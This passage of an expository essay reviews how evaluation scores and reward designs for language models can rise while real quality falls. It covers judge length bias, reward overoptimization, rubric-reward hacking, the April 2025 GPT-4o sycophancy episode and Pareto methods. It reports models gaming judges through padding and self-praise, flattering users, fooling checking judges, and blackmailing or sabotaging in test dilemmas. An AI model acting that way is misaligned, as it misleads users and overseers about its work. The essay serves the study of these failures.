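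Changing the starting model may matter more. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) trained three models with deliberately incorrect rewards. Qwen3-8B's scores rose substantially, while those of similarly sized Llama and OLMo models stayed low. According to the paper, Qwen had seen the benchmark problems before, and training brought out the memorized answers even with wrong rewards. A team that tested a reward only on Qwen could easily conclude that it worked.

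*Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared accurate and flawed rewards on Qwen and Llama models. Accurate rewards gave the largest gains for both model families and every type of task. Flawed rewards helped only where the model was already well suited to the task. As in Hungry Thirsty, the reward based on the real goal was the one that kept working when the context changed.

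## Can the score rise while the model gets worse?

If an evaluation gives credit for something users don't want, the tuning loop selects for that as well as for quality, even when the test is large and the algorithm is unchanged. Under some conditions, the model ends up worse than the one the team started with.

### Quality, bias and noise

Suppose a team trains several models and scores each one. A score is the sum of three terms:

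$$S = Q + B + N$$

$Q$ is the model's true quality, how well it does what users want. $B$ is bias, the credit the evaluation wrongly gives the model or withholds from it, regardless of how many problems the test contains. $N$ is noise, which averages out as the test grows. The proxy gap contributes to $B$, and only differences in bias between models matter. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a scorer that adds the same constant to every score still ranks everything correctly.

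If the three terms are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a model with score $s$ is

$$E[Q \mid S = s] = E[Q] + (s - E[S])\,\frac{\text{var}(Q)}{\text{var}(Q) + \text{var}(B) + \text{var}(N)}$$

The fraction is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance equals var(Q) because bias and noise are independent of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the version with a single error term. If a team picks a model that scored five points above average, it should expect that fraction of the five points to be real.

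Say that quality and bias each have a standard deviation of 1 point across the models, and that noise has one of 2.2 points, as on a test of 500 problems. The real share is then 1/(1 + 1 + 4.84), or about 15%. Without noise it is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and no number of extra problems can raise it further. For the best of 20 models, the expected lead over the average breaks down as follows:

| Test | Total lead | From quality | From bias | From noise |
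|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 problems | 4.9 points | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited problems | 2.6 points | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

The larger test nearly doubles both the real gain and the bias of the winning model, because luck no longer decides the winner.

Under these assumptions, selection can waste effort but can't lower expected quality, because the fraction is always positive. Expected quality can fall only if bias tends to be higher in models with lower quality. When quality and bias are correlated, the numerator becomes var(Q) + cov(Q, B), which is negative when the covariance is below −var(Q). This requires bias to vary more from model to model than quality does, because a correlation can't go below −1. With standard deviations of 1 point for quality and 2 for bias, a correlation of −0.6 and no noise, the fraction is about −0.08, so a model that scores five points above average has an expected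 quality about 0.4 points below average. The translation model that raised its readability score by not writing Japanese is an extreme example of a higher score with lower quality.

### How a judge's preference for length gets into the reward

The best-documented bias of judge models is a preference for longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models summarized 200 newspaper articles and four judge models compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

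Some of that 74% may be deserved, since a longer summary can contain more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effects of length and content separately by padding some answers without improving them and cutting others short. Three judge models favoured the padded answers, while a Claude model slightly favoured the unpadded ones. All four preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time. So these judges can distinguish quality, but most also favour length, and switching judges may reverse the bias.

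A team can reward length without intending to. In another invented example, a team trains an assistant with a reward component for completeness, which counts how many relevant points an answer covers. The team raises the component's weight from 0.2 to 0.3, and the answers grow longer but no better, because the additional points are trivial. The team's judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, so the new model beats the old one in about 60% of 500 comparisons. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the result is 4.5 standard errors above an even split. The team can reasonably rule out luck, and 5,000 comparisons would make it even more certain. It keeps the new weight and starts the next round of tuning from there.

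The training reward in this example has no term for length, and the team did not use the judge in training. The judge's preference for long answers reached the model through the team's decision. The team could make this mistake without knowing about that preference, and could avoid it by comparing answers of equal length or by reading a few dozen answers.

Other biases can affect the score in the same way. Wahi describes a production system in which revising the prompt, without changing weights of any kind, raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual job, didn't change. Wahi argues that training, selecting among outputs and editing a prompt can all exploit the same flaw in a scorer, provided the method can produce the behaviour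 that the flaw rewards and favour it.

### When the model trains on the flawed score itself

Researchers have studied a more direct route, in which the flawed score is the training reward, in much more detail. Gao and colleagues needed a true score that they could measure cheaply, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores.

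The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. As a measure of how far optimization had gone, they used the KL divergence, which is zero when the model still responds exactly as it did at the start and grows as its responses change. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

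The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it using data with up to 1,000 samples and confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline began later. A penalty on KL divergence had only the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

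Independent normal errors can't produce that decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length stops helping. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the loss of accuracy. Their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between responses that resembled its training data and on 58.10% of the others. Guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar responses also became more common as training went on.

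*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Adding a correction for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias doesn't necessarily protect against the rest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall with rubric rewards.

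Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

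where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This is close kin to the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ on the luck of the best of $k$ runs, and the proof uses the same steps. Optimizing beyond $K \approx \ln(pM)$ therefore can't add true reward and risks losing some. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, a formula with the square root of $\ln M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. If $p$ were 1 and the gain followed the bound exactly, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The experiments selected and reweighted existing responses, so the law still awaits a test with actual policy training.

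In real training, the reward can rise while the model gets much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO on a flawed reward. On 320 held-out examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right, a loss of 43 percentage points. The proxy reward rose, and the answers grew by 86 words on average and used more legal jargon. The decline began early. On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. The KL divergence stayed below 0.01 over those steps, so a model can evidently get much worse while changing little by this measure.

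A tuning team applies much less pressure than this. Reinforcement learning responds to the reward of every answer, perhaps millions of times, while the team reads a few scores per round and can act on them only by changing its reward components. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 2 for the best of 20 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Choosing among 20 training runs is similar, except that the team draws whole models instead of responses. By this comparison, a team is unlikely to get as far along the curve through selection alone. But even light selection can favor a worse model if one of the 20 rewards is badly exploitable, because reinforcement learning has already exploited it before the team sees the score.

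### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a reward that passed its evaluations is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

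OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights or reports retraining the model without the new signal.

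A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, shows how changes that are harmless separately could do this. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. When optimization is weak, training changes the frequency of agreement by approximately $\beta\,\text{Cov}(g, R)$, where $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is now the strength of optimization and the covariance is over the responses of the model before training. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses earn more on average. For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance is

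$$\text{Cov}(g, R) = w_1\,\text{Cov}(g, r_1) + w_2\,\text{Cov}(g, r_2)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward contributes −0.05 and each of three changes adds 0.02. Any one change brings the total to −0.03, so training still makes the model less sycophantic, but all three bring it to +0.01, so training makes the model more sycophantic. A team that tested the changes one at a time would miss the problem. Shapira and colleagues trace the positive covariance to people who prefer answers that agree with them, and in their experiments the difference in reward predicted which way the model's behaviour moved.

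OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the positive test results and these impressions, and it decided to launch the model.

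More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so the test shared at least part of its bias with the new reward. If people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, a larger sample only measures that approval more precisely. The testers were useful because their errors differed from those of the A/B test.

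Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat personality, deception and similar problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback early. It also said it was revising how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In this episode, people approved a change to the reward because the evaluations they were watching missed the same problem the reward did, not because they had tuned weights round after round until the score was high.

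### Training on cases that resemble the test

*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares improving a test score with improving the behaviour behind it. The test puts Claude in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases. The experiments concern training data, not reward weights, and most used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

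The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good responses. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides the symptom that the test was meant to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

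The improvement did carry over with a different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of imitation dilemmas, and it had the best overall result for misbehaviour in the audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter a great deal, since the rate went back up to 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

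The best imitation dilemmas contained reasons too, so the comparison doesn't cleanly show that teaching reasons generalizes and teaching actions doesn't. Unlike those dilemmas, the advice data didn't resemble the test, so an improvement on the test was evidence of generalization. For the same reason, a reward-tuning team can trust a gain more when the evaluation doesn't resemble anything in the reward.

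### When the gains are real

Evaluations are still useful, because a better score can come with better behavior in real use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the comparable GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the reward, but it did extend beyond OpenAI's prepared prompts.

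Gains from repeated tuning against public benchmarks can also carry over to other tests. Anthropic had Claude agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, with more than 150 attempts in a single run on deception. The best methods also improved scores on benchmarks that the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities, but it checked those abilities only on a limited set of tests chosen in advance.

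The harm depends partly on which score people optimize. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) trained a text-to-speech model on one automatic quality score at a time. With SCOREQ, the reward rose almost to its maximum while every independent judge's rating fell and the audio degenerated into padding. A KL penalty didn't prevent this. Two other scores, Distill-MOS and DNSMOS, did no measurable harm, and human listeners rated the results about as highly as the original model's. Nothing in the scores themselves showed beforehand which would cause harm. Training on an equally weighted sum of word errors and two of the quality scores also kept every judge's rating within the original range, even though one of those scores, UTMOSv2, made the speech worse when it was the only reward.

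Whether picking the highest-scoring candidate makes the real result worse also depends on the candidates available. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language-model agents wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA and could check them on a small synthetic test. As one agent kept revising its program against this test, the program's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699. To check whether the repeated revision was to blame, the researchers also took programs that agents had written in one attempt and picked the one with the best synthetic score. In one pool, the more programs they picked from, the worse the winner did on the full benchmark, because the search became more likely to find a program that did well only on the synthetic test. Another pool had no such programs, and its winner improved steadily before levelling off.

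These results fit the formula, in which selection helps when the candidates differ mostly in quality and hurts when a few of them have a large bias that comes at the expense of quality. A tuning team can rarely tell from the watched score which situation it is in. To find out, it needs a measurement with different errors, such as live use, human listeners or a benchmark built by another method. For GPT-5, OpenAI also measured the behaviour it wanted to remove, whereas for GPT-4o it had relied on approval as a stand-in for good answers.

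### The missing experiment on people

No controlled experiment appears to have isolated hand-tuning against evaluations as the cause of such a decline. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. Gao and colleagues studied optimization by algorithms, Kutasov and colleagues varied the training data, and the pools in *The Little Scientist* came from AI agents.

Two user studies, with 11 practitioners each, come close to measuring the effect of tuning reward weights against evaluation scores. Muslimani and colleagues had people tune reward weights with or without a score for agreement with an expert, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* had them choose between finished reward functions with and without a similar aid. Both studies tested whether the aid helped, but neither compared people who retrained a model and read its evaluation score after each change with people who didn't,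 so they don't show how much that process helps or harms.

A suitable experiment would give many teams the same starting reward and the same number of training runs. Half would see the watched evaluation after each run, and the other half would commit to all their settings in advance. Users would then judge the models without knowing which team had trained each one. If the first group had higher watched scores but users liked its models less, the cause would be changing the settings in response to the scores. With 20 teams and ten training runs each, the experiment would need 200 runs, which is affordable for a simulated robot but expensive for a large language model.

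## What happens when the reward is a rubric that people revise?

A team that trains on a rubric can add, delete or reword criteria as well as change weights. Each change to the criteria affects training only through the verdicts of a judge model. The reward can therefore rise without the answers getting better, either because the judge credits answers for things they don't contain or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

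### From written criteria to one reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO turned the rewards into advantages. In one version of the method, the judge decides separately whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

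$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. These four numbers fixed the exchange rates for every question in the dataset.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table applies a shortened form of the rubric to two invented answers. One recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no working. The other calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends all of it.

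| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the deficit formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the working, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
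| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The full-dose answer recommends five times the safe dose and meets only the first half of the fourth criterion. But if the judge overlooks the second half, that answer's reward rises to 0.45, almost as high as the cautious answer's.

In the other version, the judge is given the whole rubric with its labels and rates the response from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, models trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's rating without a rubric. They describe fixed sums as easier to interpret and control but potentially brittle. A judge that weighs the criteria itself can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but nobody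 can look up how much weight it gave each criterion or change that weight by editing a number.

Their ablations suggest that the choice of criteria matters more than the weights. With training and test questions both from HealthBench, training on the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, and training on only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Removing the importance labels gave the highest score, 38.8%. Each figure is a single score, so the gain from removing the labels may be noise, but there was no sign that the labels helped.

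### Training against one judge and testing against three

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. They trained the same kind of small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward came from the judge.

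Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and the strong judge on about 92% of both. To see what training did with the errors, the researchers looked every 25 steps at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

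With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. Part of the rise under the weak judge may have come from the model running out of real improvements to make, since the rate counts only new credits. But the panel's reward on medicine also stopped improving after rising from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250. It ended at 0.36, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same growth in false credits.

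The two medical runs also scored differently on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and a different grader. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so seed noise could account for some of the difference.

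The 53,447 false credits fell into three patterns. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can try to prevent such errors by splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what earns credit. However, the panel can also be wrong. Measured against human experts, the strong judge did about as well as the panel's members, and the weak judge scored only about four to six points lower on a 100-point scale.

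Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were when the rubric was hidden. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. Before any training, the medical model in the same test scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score the weak-judge run reached without it.

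### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

To answer the second question, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

| Rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Original | Trained |
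|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than anticipating all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer responses can meet more criteria but also have more room for false claims, and average length rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

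The judges without the rubric also had criteria. Their instructions named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The two sets of criteria led to conflicting ratings, and no doctor or patient decided between them. Still, a lower rating for factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test what seems the obvious remedy, giving more weight to the neglected criteria. *Rubric Dropout* tested a different remedy, randomly hiding about 30% or 50% of the criteria during training and hiding the same ones for every response in a group. This reduced reward hacking without lowering the peak score. Reweighting the criteria instead of hiding them did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

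### Biases planted in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a controlled environment, CHERRL, in which they planted a known bias. One judge graded each response against its rubric. A second judge looked for a single quirk, and any response that had it received a bonus of 0.5. The four quirks were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. For each quirk, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct.

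The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. Hacking is counted as starting at the step when the bonus had pulled the reward clearly away from the rubric score and the quirk had become common among high-scoring responses. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the quirk was more common in responses that did the task well.

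| Data | Rewarded quirk | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the model found a quirk sooner if the quirk was already correlated with good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together. There were only six cases, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. A bigger bonus made hacking start earlier but didn't much change how fast it spread afterwards.

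Comparing rubrics by short training runs can miss a harmful bias. A team that stopped at step 200 would have seen nothing wrong with a judge that rewards self-praise, yet this bias did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 with the unbiased reward, but fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. The harm did not show up on every outside test. On an instruction-following benchmark, the VerInstruct model trained with the bonus scored about ten points lower than the one trained without it, but it scored two points higher on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers in pairs.

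Reading the training logs worked better. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent found all six cases and dated them to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three, since a compliment in one response looks harmless until it is compared with responses from earlier in training.

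### What each method of revision looks at

A fixed rubric can't account for habits that the model picks up later, so several methods revise it. They differ in the information they use to make the revisions.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) revise the rubric before training, using answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes a first version, scores a pool of these answers and adds criteria that distinguish the two with the highest scores. It then repeats the process with the new rubric. The method concentrates on the best answers because a reward that misranks them does far more damage than one that misranks the worst. If training penalizes departures from the starting model with strength $\beta$, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$,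 63% of the trained model's responses come from what the reward ranks as the top tenth.

On medical questions, the first rubric produced a model that beat a stronger Qwen model 21.7% of the time, and four rounds of revision with varied answers raised this to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to remove any mismatch between the preferences behind the rubric and those behind the test, but the win rate therefore doesn't measure whether GPT-4.1's preferences are good. On HealthBench, a more independent check, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Revising the first rubric once with answers from a weaker model raised the win rate slightly, to 22.4%, but lowered the HealthBench score to 0.291.

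*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to revise rubrics during training as the model changes. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria. The final test scored responses to other prompts against their original human-written rubrics, without the new criteria, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the training judge. Models trained with the revised rubrics scored 63.2 on everyday prompts and 41.5 on expert science questions, compared with 61.0 and 39.2 for models trained with fixed human-written rubrics.

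On AlpacaEval, a public benchmark where a judge compares answers, training on the fixed rubrics raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the win rate corrected for length barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.0%. Revising the rubrics during training raised the ordinary win rate to 55.0% and the corrected one to 30.4%. The revisions therefore seem to have improved quality somewhat, though much less than the uncorrected figure suggests.

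In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer research questions by searching the web. GPT-4.1 reads a group of the model's responses and the search results, then proposes criteria that reward useful new findings and penalize bad habits, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations look precise. After scoring the group, the system deletes every criterion on which all responses got the same score and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. This suits GRPO, but it can also keep criteria that the judge grades erratically, since verdicts made by coin flip would have the largest standard deviation.

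Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores by 6 to 16 points on four outside benchmarks, whose rubrics people had written or checked. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so the gains reflect the whole stage, not just the changing criteria. The benchmarks are a reasonably independent test of the finished model, because Shao and colleagues derived the training criteria from the model's own responses and searches, not from benchmark failures.

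### Adding a criterion after reading the failures

A team that revises its rubric by hand will probably start with the benchmark items the model got wrong. Suppose a medical benchmark has 200 questions worth 10 points each, and the model earns 1,200 of the 2,000 points, or 60%. The team reads the failures and notices that 120 of the questions have a 2-point criterion for saying when to seek urgent care, which the model meets on only 30 of them. It adds this criterion to its training rubrics and trains again. The new model meets the criterion on 108 of the 120 questions. If nothing else changes, it gains 78 × 2 = 156 points, and its score rises to 67.8%.

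This could well be a legitimate correction. If patients need that advice and the old rubric omitted it, the team learned something about the task from the failures, and Knox and colleagues accept that kind of adjustment. The team would then want the criterion even if no benchmark rewarded it, and would apply it only to questions where symptoms might become dangerous. A doctor would find the new warnings specific and useful.

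The score would rise just as much if a template had put urgent care into most of the benchmark's rubrics and the model had learned to end every answer with the same stock sentence. On another benchmark that mentioned urgent care in only 10 of its 200 rubrics, the same change in behaviour would add about 0.65 points instead of 7.8. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many rubrics include the criterion.

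Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model looks more like the second case. It included 60.4% of the safety disclaimers specified in the rubrics, up from 25.6%, the largest increase of any category. But judges who weren't given the rubrics rated its safety slightly lower than before.

Using the same judge for training and evaluation makes this kind of mistake harder to notice, because the judge can give the same undeserved credit in both. A team that both trained and evaluated with GPT-4o-mini would have kept one of the last checkpoints of the weak-judge runs, well after the panel's scores had peaked. Using a different judge for evaluation helps, but not always. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes policies that were trained with a reasoning model as the judge and learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge meant to catch them.

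Having the same people write the training rubrics and the test may matter less. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training on rubrics written by HealthBench's own physicians led to a HealthBench score of 34.8%, while training on rubrics that a model had written from reference answers led to 35.9%. If copying the test writers' habits were a big advantage, the physicians' rubrics should have led to the higher score.

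Rubrics that share a form can mislead even when their writers and judges are different. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly list things to include, which carry 76.1% of the weight. Training raised the HealthBench score of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model from 0.212 to 0.308. But when the three panel models compared the trained and original models' answers to the same prompts without a rubric, they rated the original slightly higher overall, at 4.64 against 4.41.

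## Do Pareto methods remove the choice of weights?

Reward weights and rubric points both fix a trade-off before training, when nobody knows what policy will result. Pareto methods postpone that decision by producing a range of policies with different trade-offs, from which someone then picks one. Supporters often also argue mathematically that a fixed weighted sum can't reach some of the best trade-offs. Whether that matters depends on how people use the policy.

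### Dominance, fronts and dents

Suppose a team wants an assistant to write explanations that are thorough and easy to read, and scores each quality from 0 to 1. The team has four policies, and each policy's two scores are the same for every answer it writes.

| Policy | Thoroughness | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C dominates D, so nobody who wants both qualities has a reason to choose D. No policy dominates A, B or C, so these three make up the Pareto front. Ranking them requires more information about what people want.

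A weighted sum supplies that information. With a weight of $w$ on thoroughness and $1-w$ on readability, A totals $w$, B totals $1-w$, and C always totals 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total.

A plot of thoroughness against readability shows why no weights select C. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the total means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last policy. C lies below the straight line from A to B, so whatever the weights, the sliding line passes C before it reaches the last policy, which is A or B. If C scored 0.6 on both qualities, it would lie above the line from A to B, and any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

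A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every choice of linear weights. Here it consists of A and B, while the Pareto front also includes C.

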